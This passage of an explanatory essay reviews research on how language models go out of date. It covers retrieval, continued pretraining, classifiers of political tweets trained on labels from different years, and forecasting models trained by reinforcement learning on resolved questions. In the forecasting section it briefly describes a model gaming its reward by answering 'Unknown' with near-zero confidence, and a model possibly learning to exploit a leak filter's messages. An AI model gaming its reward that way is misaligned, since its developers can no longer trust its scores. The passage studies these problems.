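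A gain from retrieval also doesn't measure how out of date a model was. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, then let the models consult either documents they had never seen or documents from their own training data. The familiar documents gave 72% to 92% of the improvement that the unseen ones gave. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having the relevant passage at hand, which would also help a fully up-to-date model. The questions tested general and scientific knowledge, so the proportion could be different for recent news.

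### When the article contains the answer

In their last test, Dai and colleagues gave each model the article the question came from. Accuracy approached 90% for every model except GPT-3.5, which did much worse. Most models still scored lower on later news than on earlier news.

Mapping drift cannot explain this decline, because the model only has to read the answer in the article and no longer has to judge how events tend to turn out. If the article reports that the film is going to Hulu, the right answer is Hulu, as it would have been for such an article in 2020.

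Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to outdated internal representations of language. The word "Covid-19", for example, does not appear in text written before 2020, so a model trained only on that text may misinterpret a sentence that depends on it. The hypothesis is reasonable, and if it is right, the solution is to train on newer text, since the model can learn new words and names without anyone scoring its forecasts.

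Memory could produce the same pattern, though. Suppose a model gets 12% of questions wrong when it relies on the article alone, but can answer a quarter of those from its training data if the event came before its cutoff. It would score 91% on news from before the cutoff and 88% on later news, even though it reads both equally well. Later questions may also be harder or contain more mistakes. Refusals matter less here, since even Mixtral refused at most about 4% of questions when it had the article.

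Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the right article to a stale version and an updated version of the same model. If stale language is the problem, the update should help more with recent news than with old news.

### StreamingQA: the same comparison in 2022

Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022), in *StreamingQA*, had already run that comparison on smaller models. They collected 11 million news articles from 2007 to 2020 and wrote or generated dated questions about them. One version of each model had learned from news up to the end of 2019 and another from news up to the end of 2020. A third version started with the news up to 2019 and then received monthly updates. They scored answers by F1, which here measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, from 0 to 1. On the generated questions the results included these:

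| What the model had | Recent news | Older news |
|---|---|---|
| No articles, training to end of 2019 | 0.182 | 0.158 |
| No articles, training to end of 2020 | 0.239 | 0.150 |
| Up-to-date search index, training to end of 2019 | 0.562 | 0.458 |
| Up-to-date search index, monthly training through 2020 | 0.578 | 0.470 |
| The right article, training to end of 2019 | 0.727 | 0.721 |
| The right article, training to end of 2020 | 0.734 | 0.727 |

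When the model was given the right article, a year of extra training raised its score by 0.007 on recent news and 0.006 on older news. If the training had fixed a problem with outdated language, the gain should have been clearly larger on recent news, but the two were nearly equal. The extra year was 2020, when the pandemic filled the news with new vocabulary, so this was a fairly hard test. It covers only one year of ageing, however, whereas GPT-3.5, whose training data ends in September 2021, was more than three years out of date by the end of the Daily Oracle period.

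Most of the gain came from adding new articles to the search index. The same kind of model scored about 0.25 on recent news when the index ended nine months before the questions, and about 0.57 when the index was current. Adding monthly training raised the score by another 0.016.

Supplying the right article instead of relying on the search added 0.166, ten times as much as the monthly training. The search found the right article among its first 20 results for only 57% of the recent questions, and for 43% when the system ignored dates. It did especially poorly on famous names because so many articles mention them. A model's own knowledge is strongest on those names, which is probably why updating the model still helped a little.

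These were questions about events that the news had already reported, so StreamingQA measures the repair of factual knowledge and not forecasting.

### Training further on new text

By 2025 researchers could test repeated updating on a far larger scale, for instance with *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark built from 114 monthly crawls of the web. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the Daily Oracle conclusion most directly in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They further trained six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages from after the models' training cutoffs, then scored them on Daily Oracle without giving them any articles.

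The main measure, macro-F1, averages a score over the possible answers, so a model that answers "yes" to everything does badly. Macro-F1 rose by 0.043 on average on questions about events after the original cutoff, and five of the six models improved. OLMo2-7B gained about 0.09, while Llama-3.2-1B lost about 0.01. Only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the main training set, though other pages could have reported the same events.

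Öncel and colleagues therefore made more questions from pages published after all the training text. The models could not have read the answers, so these questions test forecasting. Again five of the six models improved, and the average score of all six rose by 0.028, from 0.494 to 0.522. This is the best evidence here that newer text improves forecasts as well as memory, but the gain is small. When the researchers repeated the training for two of the models, the scores moved by up to 0.015 in either direction. They also reported the best of several training settings for each model, which probably inflates the results.

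It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from being up to date. Scores on events from before the original cutoff rose by 0.027, almost exactly as much as scores on the unseen future events. Öncel and colleagues attribute the rise on old events to the many old pages that reappear in new crawls. Some of the improvement may also come from better test-taking. On true/false questions about later events, Gemma-3-1B's macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60 while its accuracy rose only from 0.56 to 0.60, so over half of the macro-F1 improvement came from a more even mix of true and false answers.

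The new training also damaged some old knowledge. Across all runs, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for every one they gained. The losses did not build up over repeated updates in Llama-3.2-3B, the only model checked for this. After training on three successive half-years of text, its score on events before 2024 barely changed (0.536 before, 0.535 after). Its score on events from the first half of 2025 rose from 0.507 to 0.589, about the same as after a single large update.

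Models that had already been trained on a lot of text for their size tended to learn less from the new text, but Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, and six models are too few to establish the pattern. All six are small, so the results don't show whether the largest models would respond the same way.

### What new text leaves unrepaired

The two largest models in that experiment had the clearest drops in score after their cutoffs. OLMo2-7B scored 0.57 on events before its cutoff and about 0.50 on later ones. Extra training on new text raised its score on the later events to about 0.58, recovering the whole loss. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.65 on events before its cutoff and 0.56 on later ones, and the extra training raised the later score by only 0.02, roughly a quarter of the loss.

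These gains did not require scoring forecasts or pairing outcomes with the inputs available beforehand. The first step in the argument for retraining on outcomes therefore fails for factual knowledge, because ordinary text supplies the missing facts and a better search index often helps more. However, the new pages contain some outcomes, as the newspaper's report on the 8:14 did, and published forecasts may have changed a few of them.

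Some of the remaining loss cannot be fixed. A model can remember that a film went to Hulu, but before the announcement it can only predict the move, and even a perfectly informed forecaster gets some predictions wrong. Neither scored forecasts nor new text would remove that error. Where the model only lacks a fact, it needs better documents or a better search.

The results don't rule out some mapping drift in the forecasts themselves. If voters became quicker to throw out governments after 2022, a model trained on earlier elections would overrate a government's chances of re-election even if it had every current fact about the campaign. Daily Oracle would probably not detect this, because it marks single answers right or wrong across thousands of unrelated questions. A change confined to elections would barely affect the average, just as the new drains barely affected the railway's average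 error.

To find such a change, a researcher would give the model current facts about many elections, record the probability it gave each government, and compare those probabilities with the results. This requires election results, though perhaps only a few dozen if the change is large. Correcting the model might not require training it on them, because it could be given recent election results as inputs, like the railway's running count of delays.

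## Sorting politicians' tweets by party

Elections are too rare to show quickly that voters have changed. Politicians' tweets are plentiful and each politician's party is known, so they show much more clearly what happens when the relation between inputs and answers changes. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to tell from a single tweet whether a US politician was a Republican or a Democrat. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful because it tests new text and new labels separately.

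### New text against new labels

The classifier goes through up to three stages of training. GPT-2 comes already trained to predict the next word on web pages. An optional second stage continues this training on unlabelled text from a chosen field and period, here a random sample of tweets. The last stage, fine-tuning, trains the model on politicians' tweets labelled with the author's party. The researchers could therefore combine unlabelled text from 2020 with labelled tweets from 2015, or the other way round.

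Labeling the politicians took little work. One of the researchers marked each one as a Republican or a Democrat, and a volunteer checked the list. They left out independents, anyone who changed party between 2015 and 2020, and accounts that Twitter had suspended, including Donald Trump's.

The classifier fine-tuned on labels from 2015 had a macro-F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) on tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. Extra training on text from 2020 raised the score on 2020 tweets to 50.8. Fine-tuning on labels from 2020 instead, with no extra text, raised it to 78.0.

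A score of 48.4 is about what guessing by coin flip would give. By 2020 Democrats wrote roughly two thirds of the tweets, so such guesses would have an F1 of 40 on Republican tweets and 57 on Democratic ones, an average of 49.

The fall from 91.4 to 48.4 exaggerates the effect of age, however, because the 2020 tweets were harder to classify even with 2020 labels. The gap between 78.0 and 48.4 on the same tweets is the fairer measure. New text closed 2.4 of those 29.6 points, or 8%.

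Luu and colleagues ran the same comparison on seven other tasks. The scores below are for the most recent period in each data set, and "old" means the earliest period. All are macro-F1 except the summarization score, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

| Task and test period | Old labels only | Old labels, old text | Old labels, new text | New labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician's tweet, 2020 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 78.0 |
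| Publisher of a news article, 2015–16 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 88.2 |
| Type of a scientific term, 2010–16 | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| Conference of an AI paper, 2018–20 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Type of a name in a tweet, 2019 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| Framing of a news article, 2015–16 | 26.0 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Summary of a news article, 2015–16 | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
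| Stars in a restaurant review, 2019 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 58.3 |

On average, the party classifier lost 7.7 points for each year between training and testing, and the restaurant review classifier lost 0.3. Using labels from 2019 gave the review classifier the same score as using the old ones, presumably because people praise and complain about food in much the same words every year.

The scientific task is to decide whether a term in a computer science abstract names a method, a task, a metric or something else. Extra training on scientific papers raised the score by more than nine points. Papers from before 2000 helped almost as much as papers from the 2010s, so the model evidently needed more training on scientific writing of any date.

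Luu and colleagues conclude that new text is no substitute for new labels, and the results on six of the eight tasks support this. The clearest exception is guessing whether an AI paper appeared at the AAAI or ICML conference, where new text did as well as new labels. But the results on this task are erratic. Adding new text to a classifier that already had new labels lowered its score from 85.0 to 79.4.

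### Why labels from 2015 misled the classifier

One known change is the balance of tweets between the parties. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the reverse was true. This is label shift, and the classifier's probabilities can be corrected for it as in the influenza example. A change from 2:1 to 1:2 divides the odds that a tweet is Republican by four, so a tweet that the old classifier rates 80% likely to be Republican gets a corrected probability of 50%.

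But the reversal can explain only a small part of the loss. If the classifier recognises 95% of Republican tweets and 88% of Democratic ones, its macro-F1 is about 92 when Republicans write two thirds of the tweets and about 90 when Democrats do. The news publisher task supports this, since Luu and colleagues gave all three publishers equal numbers of articles in every period and the classifier still scored 36 points lower with the old labels.

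So the two parties' tweets must have changed in content. Luu and colleagues don't show which words were responsible, but the obvious explanation is the change of president in January 2017. An attack on the White House most likely came from a Republican in 2015 and from a Democrat in 2020. In one of their sample tweets, a Democrat accuses Trump of worse than fiddling while the planet burned. If many topics changed sides like this, the same words came to indicate the opposite party, which is mapping drift.

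Some of the loss probably has a different cause. Tweets about Covid-19 had no precedent in 2015, so they were unfamiliar to the old classifier. Luu and colleagues do not try to separate changes in language from changes in the relation between text and label. But unfamiliar topics are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the classifier also failed in the other direction. With labels from 2020, it scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, even though OpenAI trained GPT-2 well after the events of 2015. Extra text from 2015 raised that score only to 47.2.

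The result also holds for T5, a family of Google models. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) repeated the party task with it in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*. On tweets from 2020, their smallest T5 scored 59.0 when trained on labels from 2015 and 80.0 when trained on labels from 2020.

Nylund and colleagues also tried to update the 2015 classifier with unlabelled text. They trained one copy of T5 on tweets from 2015 and another on tweets from a later year, then added the difference between the two sets of weights to the classifier. This helped the larger models on the later years but did not help the smallest. The method still needed some labels, because they tried many ways of scaling the added weights and reported the best for each year, and finding the best requires labelled tweets from that year. Rescaling the classifier's own weight changes, without any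 new text, sometimes helped too.

### Events that every side discusses

Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, give a good explanation of why new text helps so little here. They collected Reddit comments from March 2017 to February 2020 and trained BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to tell which of five political forums a comment came from. Their unlabelled text was a million comments a month from two large news forums. With 20,000 labelled comments, the average macro-F1 scores were as follows, where guessing scores 20.

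| Extra text | Labels from all months | Labels from the test month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| News comments from all months | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| News comments from the test month | 43.8 | 46.1 |

Labels from the right month added about two points, but news comments from that month added no more than news comments in general had.

Training on the new text did make the model better at filling in missing words in that month's political comments, especially names. Proper nouns made up 5% of the missing words but accounted for 37% of the improvement. A model trained on comments from autumn 2018, for example, could fill in the name of Brett Kavanaugh, whose nomination to the US Supreme Court was then in the news. But all five forums were discussing Kavanaugh, so his name did little to show which forum a comment came from. Of the word fragments that improved most, about two thirds appeared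 in more than one forum in the same month. The rest appeared in an average of only 1.3 comments each out of 5,000.

The forums differed in how they talked about an event. When Trump fired his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, in March 2018, a user of r/politics sympathized with Tillerson, while a user of r/the_donald attacked him as a globalist. The news forums forbid overtly partisan posts, so a model would learn from their comments that Tillerson had been fired, but little about which side regretted it.

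This suggests that the kind of text matters. An article reporting that Democrats had criticised the sacking would connect a reaction with a party and so work partly as a label, as the newspaper's report on the 8:14 did. A model trained on enough such articles might learn which side each party now takes without anyone labelling a tweet. Random tweets and non-partisan comments don't test this well.

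*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024), a later study using larger collections of text, tested ten models on five Twitter tasks. Labels from the test period helped with hate speech and with recognising names, but hardly at all with sentiment. On the name tasks, models whose general training included tweets from the test period gained about as much from the new labels as models trained without those tweets, so training on recent text did not remove the need for new labels. The balance of labels mattered more in hate speech than it seems to in the party task. Holding the balance fixed cut the average gain from 5.2% to 3.1%.

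In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on web pages from different years and tested them on five of the tasks from Luu and colleagues, including the party task. Models did worse when the text used for their general training came from a different period than the test data, and substantial fine-tuning did not make up the loss. New text and new labels therefore both matter, though labels could still matter far more when topics move from one party to the other.

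### Training on the model's own labels

If new labels are expensive, the old classifier can supply some. In self-labelling, a model trained on old human labels labels the new data, and a second model then trains on the old human labels and the new machine-made ones together. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, tested this on three tasks and found that it helped in all of them. For RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook, the average gains in F1 points over a model with only the oldest labels were:

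| Task | New human labels | New text | Self-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews, 2001–2018 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Section of *New York Times* articles, 1987–2004 | 5.8 | −1.3 | 1.0 |

On names, self-labelling beat new human labels, but the comparison favours self-labelling because that model also trained on the old human labels, while the other trained only on the new ones. A model trained on both the old and new human labels did better than either.

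Agarwal and Nenkova also found that some classifiers don't get worse with age. RoBERTa's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose over time even when its labels were old, but its accuracy in assigning newspaper articles to sections fell. Classifiers that hadn't deteriorated still usually improved when retrained on recent labels, so an improvement from retraining doesn't prove that a classifier had deteriorated.

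In the chosen tasks, the right answer does not depend on when someone asks. "Terrible, broke in a week" is a negative review in any year. The old model's labels on new reviews are therefore mostly right, and training on them teaches the second model to handle new products and slang. This is consistent with the impossibility argument, because self-labelling adds no information about how the mapping from text to label has changed. It assumes that the old mapping still holds for most of the new data and extends it to the rest.

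That assumption fails in the party task because the 2015 classifier is about as accurate as random guessing on tweets from 2020. If it has learned that attacks on the White House come from Republicans, it will label Democratic attacks on Trump as Republican, and the second model will learn the same mistake from more examples.

Relabelling every year might work better, as frequent updates did for the ageing sensor. Some evidence suggests that part of the change was gradual. When Nylund and colleagues averaged the weights of a 2015 and a 2020 classifier, the result scored 77.7 on the years in between, compared with 68.9 and 69.7 for the two classifiers separately. But the presidency changed hands on a single day, and a classifier updated yearly would have to sort the tweets that followed using labels from before the change.

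Self-labelling also fits awkwardly with consequence-invariant training. It needs no outcomes and involves no influence on events, but it puts the model's outputs directly into its successor's training data.

### Newer models and recent context

A current language model might be able to sort the tweets by party without any new labels. Its training data covers both presidencies, so if the prompt gives a tweet's date and the president's name, the model could infer that an attack on the White House in 2020 probably came from a Democrat. The president's party would then be context the model can look up, like the list of rebuilt railway lines.

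No one appears to have repeated the year-by-year comparison on a 2025 or 2026 model with recent context in its prompt. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) still describes the effects of time on classifiers as understudied. The nearest recent result is from *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), which compares language models with older classifiers on Reddit comments. On political discussions, GPT-4o scored 0.776 and the best older classifier scored 0.659. On general discussions, the scores were closer, at 0.606 and 0.579. The scores are compared by kind of discussion, not by year, so they show that a larger model is better at inferring political alignment but not how its accuracy changes over time.

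A proper test would use tweets from after the model's knowledge cutoff, because a model trained on text from 2015 to 2020 is not out of date for those years. It would compare the model's score with nothing added to the prompt, with recent news articles added, and with a few dozen recent tweets labeled by party added. If the model scored as well with the articles as with the labeled tweets, the need for labels that Luu and colleagues found would be largely a limitation of small models.

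### Labels the classifier cannot change

For GPT-2, at least, correcting the drift required recent labels. That still doesn't support training on influenced outcomes, because the classifier had no influence on the labels. A Democratic senator remains a Democrat whichever party the classifier assigns to her tweets. The Reddit labels are also independent of the classifier, since they record where a user posted the comment.

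New labels are also easy to get. Because the data set excludes politicians who switched parties, the party list used to label tweets from 2015 also works for the same people's tweets from 2020. Only newly elected politicians have to be looked up.

A classifier could still influence the tweets. Agarwal and Nenkova mention spam filtering, where the language of spam changes in response to the filter. If a platform hid tweets that a classifier marked as Republican, Republicans might start to write differently. The party labels would still be correct, but the classifier would be retrained on text it had helped to shape. If its use made the parties easier to tell apart, it would look more accurate. Luu and colleagues avoided this problem because their classifier was a research model trained on tweets that politicians had already written.

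## Language models trained on forecasting questions already resolved

A forecast's label arrives only after the event, whereas the politicians' party labels existed before the classifier read any tweets. A developer who wants to train a model on outcomes must therefore either wait for new events or use old ones that the model doesn't know about. Since 2024, researchers have mostly used old events, pairing real outcomes with the information that was available beforehand. The argument for influenced outcomes is about this kind of training, but in most cases the forecaster did not exist when the events happened, so it could not have influenced them.

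### From a resolved question to a change in the weights

The questions come from sites such as Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket, where people forecast events for points or money. Each question has a rule for deciding the answer, an opening date, a closing date and eventually an outcome. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 48,754 questions from five such sites and built what they believe was the first automated system to come near the accuracy of the participants' combined forecast. One question, opened on 17 April 2023, asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May. A frozen valve had just stopped one attempt, and Elon Musk had promised another within days. The rocket lifted off on 20 April.

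To use this question later, the developer has to limit the model to what was known in mid-April 2023. Ideally the model's training data ends before then, so that it can't remember the outcome. Its news search must also return only articles published by the pretended date. Halawi and colleagues used up to five pretended dates per question, spaced between the opening and closing dates. A question such as "will this happen by 30 April?" resolves early only when the answer is yes, so spacing the dates up to the day of resolution would have revealed the answer. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave some models a tool for reading Wikipedia revisions instead.

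The model reads the articles and states a probability, which the developer usually scores with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for Starship scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the rocket had stayed on its pad, the same forecast would have scored 0.49. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

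This is the squared error from the railway example. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Suppose the chance of liftoff really was 70%. A forecast of 70% then scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, where lower is better, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not a proper rule. Under it, a forecast of 70% would score 0.42 on average and a forecast of 100% only 0.30, so training would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

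Halawi and colleagues asked a model for forecasts with written reasoning on their training questions, all resolved before June 2023. They kept the answers that scored better than the human crowd and, as the last step, changed a model's weights by fine-tuning it to imitate those answers. On 914 questions from June 2023 or later, the finished system scored 0.179, where lower is better. The crowd scored 0.149, and the best model without news or fine-tuning scored 0.208. The system closed about half the gap to the crowd, although the news search and the averaging of several forecasts also contributed.

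### Reinforcement learning on outcomes

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer, not examples to imitate. Most of the newer systems use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm makes those that score better than the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If four answers to the Starship question give 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, with an average of 0.135. Lower scores are better, so training reinforces the reasoning that led to 70% and 80%. A single launch is poor evidence that 80% was sensible, but over thousands of questions, the events that don't happen favor lower forecasts, and the forecasts should come to match how often such events happen.

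A standard step in GRPO upsets that balance, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *AlphaBet*. The algorithm normally divides each group's scores by their spread. If a model gives forecasts near 80% for events that happen 80% of the time, raising a forecast by one point improves the score by about 0.004 when the event happens and worsens it by about 0.016 when it doesn't. The gains and losses therefore cancel out on average. After the division, the gain and the loss are the same size, and because gains are four times as common, training pushes the forecasts towards 100%. Ye and colleagues found that the division made forecasts too extreme, while the outcome the model rated most likely was correct about as often as before. Long training can have a similar effect, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), which treats forecasts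 near 0% or 100% as a likely sign that the model isn't searching and reasoning properly.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an early system of this type, a 14-billion-parameter model rewarded with the negative Brier score. The model matched OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and had half its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, reported a 27% better Brier score for the larger Qwen3-32B.

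Forecasting sites don't produce enough questions for large-scale training, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, wrote theirs from the news. One language model turned about 248,000 articles into 745,000 draft questions, such as which country would host COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025. Another model removed the bad ones, leaving 52,183. The dataset cost about $3,000. Cleaning was necessary because more than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, and training on the uncleaned set made the model worse.

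These questions have no list of options, so the model gives an answer and states how confident it is. Chandak and colleagues found that the Brier score alone was a poor reward. The model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because a correct guess made with low confidence received very little reward. Adding a point for each correct answer cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still gets the highest expected reward by stating its confidence accurately.

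In these systems the developers gathered the articles before training. This limits what the model can learn, because skill can't make up for a fact missing from the prompt. Ye and colleagues therefore let the model search for itself during training, as did Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) in *Do Your Own Research*. Ye and colleagues also asked about each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 exercises. Using all the dates instead of one per event improved the model's score from 0.668 to 0.626, so developers can get more out of old outcomes before they need new ones.

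In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on events that had not happened yet. Every evening their system collected 500 questions due to resolve the next day and stored the model's forecasts. A day later it looked up the outcomes and updated the model's weights.

| System | Training questions | Period of those questions | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 3,762 from five forecasting sites | before June 2023 | from June 2023 |
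| Chandak and colleagues | 52,183 from news articles | January 2024 to April 2025 | May to August 2025 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events from Polymarket | August 2025 to February 2026 | March to May 2026 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | after the original model's release | after the last training question |
| Han and colleagues | 500 new ones a day | eight consecutive days | after the eighth day |

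Afifi and colleagues report that their small model beat every frontier model they tested, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those on which the market was undecided and hid the market price, but the human crowd still scored 0.189 on them. Training mostly helped by reducing calibration error, which fell by 31%, and by getting the model to submit a forecast nearly every time, when it had previously failed to do so on 21% of questions.

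Ye and colleagues have a stronger result. They add up squared errors over all possible outcomes of an event, so their scores run higher. GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.731 before training and 0.626 afterwards, while spreading the probability evenly scores 0.771. The market was still well ahead: on a geometric average, it gave the outcome that occurred about one and a half times the probability that the trained model did.

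### Errors in tests on past events

Almost all these scores come from backtesting, which means asking a model to forecast events whose outcomes the tester already knows. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the ways this goes wrong.

Sometimes a forecaster can deduce the answer to a question from the fact that it has already resolved. Suppose a test in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 and uses only resolved questions can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset, and at least 10% in another benchmark, allowed this kind of deduction.

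Search engines also leak later information. A page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can leak, because today's search engines rank old pages by what later turned out to matter. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology.

A model's stated knowledge cutoff is also unreliable. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, but when told that the cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Biden and Xi on 15 November 2023. That may have been a good guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

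Question sets can be biased as well. News reports things that happen, so questions written from news have recognisable answers. Paleka and colleagues trained a small classifier from 2021 on Daily Oracle's questions without any articles. Its accuracy reached up to 80% on the four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, but only 55% and 59% on questions from Metaculus and Manifold. This bias matters more in training than in testing, because a model trained on outcomes can be rewarded for learning how question writers think.

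Newer systems take some of these precautions. Chandak and colleagues replaced the search engine with fixed monthly snapshots of the news, and used only articles published at least a month before a question resolved. Afifi and colleagues kept a live search but filtered its results with a list of banned sites, a date filter and a language model that judged each page. In one of their published examples, the forecasting model is told that the leak filter has rejected a page. That could be a clue, since the web probably has more revealing pages about a meeting that took place than about one that didn't, and a model trained with such messages might learn to use it. Live questions avoid leaks altogether, but Han and colleagues had to wait a day for each result, and about 36% of the questions had no outcome available when the system checked.

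### A lasting skill or the habits of one period

If a trained model does better in a clean backtest, it may have learned to weigh evidence, which should help in any year, or it may have learned relations that held only during the period of its training events.

About a third of Afifi's training questions concern cryptocurrency and finance. If prices mostly rose in those months, and 65% of questions about whether a price would go up resolved as yes, training would push the model towards predicting 65%. If the market then turned and only 45% resolved as yes, the trained model's avoidable error on these questions would be (0.65 − 0.45)² = 0.04, compared with 0.0025 for an untrained model that predicts 50%. If training instead lowers the model's 90% forecasts to 70%, the gain lasts as long as the events it would have forecast at 90% happen 70% of the time. That rate probably depends more on the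 model than on the news.

Ye and colleagues tested how much of the improvement from training came from finding better evidence and how much from forecasting better with the same evidence. They saved the articles that the model found before and after training, then had each version forecast from each set without searching further. With the original articles, training improved the score from 0.702 to 0.642 (lower is better). Switching to the articles found by the trained version improved it to 0.628. So roughly four fifths of the gain came from turning the same evidence into better probabilities, and the rest from finding better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which had no part in the training, also forecast slightly better from the trained version's articles.

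When given no articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than spreading the probability evenly, and the trained model scored 0.765, about the same as an even spread. If training had taught the model much about how events turned out in that period, it should have beaten the even spread by more. It seems instead to have learned not to be confident without a reason. That skill is modest, but there is no obvious reason for it to become outdated.

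Results from Chandak and colleagues support the same conclusion. After training on news questions, their model's confidence also became more accurate on tests of general facts and graduate-level science, whose answers don't change from month to month. They also found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order. If the relations had been changing fast, training on the most recent questions last should have helped.

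Some results suggest that the skill is narrower than this. Training only on the open-ended news questions did not improve the same researchers' results on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and training only on yes-or-no questions did little for the open-ended ones. But Han and colleagues trained on yes-or-no questions and saw gains on a benchmark that also included multiple-choice and numerical questions.

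Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained on a question about who won an election has learned who won, so a later training question about that party's primaries will be easier than it should be. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model practices only short-range forecasts. They also show that a whole test period can reward a lucky bet. Suppose a coin is tossed many times, and one hidden event determines whether it lands heads two thirds or one third of the time. A forecaster who honestly says 50% every time never gets the best score, because someone who bets on the hidden event and guesses right will do better. A developer who tries many models on one period and keeps the best scorer may be selecting a lucky bet that won't carry over to the next period.

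The direct test would be to freeze the trained model, keep supplying it with current news, and compare it every month with the original model on the same new questions. Changes in difficulty from month to month would affect both models, so a shrinking advantage would mean that some of what the trained model learned had gone out of date. A third copy, retrained regularly on recent outcomes, would show whether retraining restores the advantage. The test would need many questions. If the gap between two models' Brier scores typically varies by 0.3 from question to question, a hundred questions a month measure the average gap only to within about 0.03, which is as large as many of the gains being measured.

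Nobody seems to have run this test over a long period, but Chandak and colleagues came close. They split their 302 test questions by month, from May to August 2025, and gave every model the same kind of recent articles. All the models' scores fell gradually, and the trained models stayed ahead of their original versions throughout. Because the original versions declined too, outdated outcome training can't have caused the decline. Chandak and colleagues had expected it, reasoning that events further in the future are harder to forecast. However, four months is a short period, and August had only 47 questions, so its accuracy figures are uncertain by about seven percentage points.

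Another comparison covers a longer gap but is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster method of Chandak and colleagues to GLM-4.5-Air and tested the trained model on events from March to May 2026. The Brier score got worse on one benchmark, from 0.731 to 0.765, and improved on another, from 0.612 to 0.583. If they used the original questions, which end in April 2025, the training data was about a year old by then. But GLM-4.5-Air came out in July 2025 and may have memorized some of those events, which would have spoiled the training. Ye and colleagues attribute the weak result to the method's reliance on articles gathered in advance, since the trained model searched less than the untrained one.

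The daily training in FutureWorld doesn't settle the question either. The researchers tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, and accuracy generally rose over the eight days. But the last version had both the most recent training and the most training, so either could explain the rise. The researchers could have separated these explanations by also training a control group for eight days on older questions.

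So there is little sign so far that outcome training goes stale within a few months, and no good measurement beyond that.

### When a forecaster can have influenced its own training data

A model cannot have influenced the outcome of a question that resolved before the model existed. For example, no forecast by a model built in 2024 can have delayed a rocket launch in April 2023. Training on such a question still puts an outcome label into the weights, but the third step of the argument, that the predictor influenced the label, is false.

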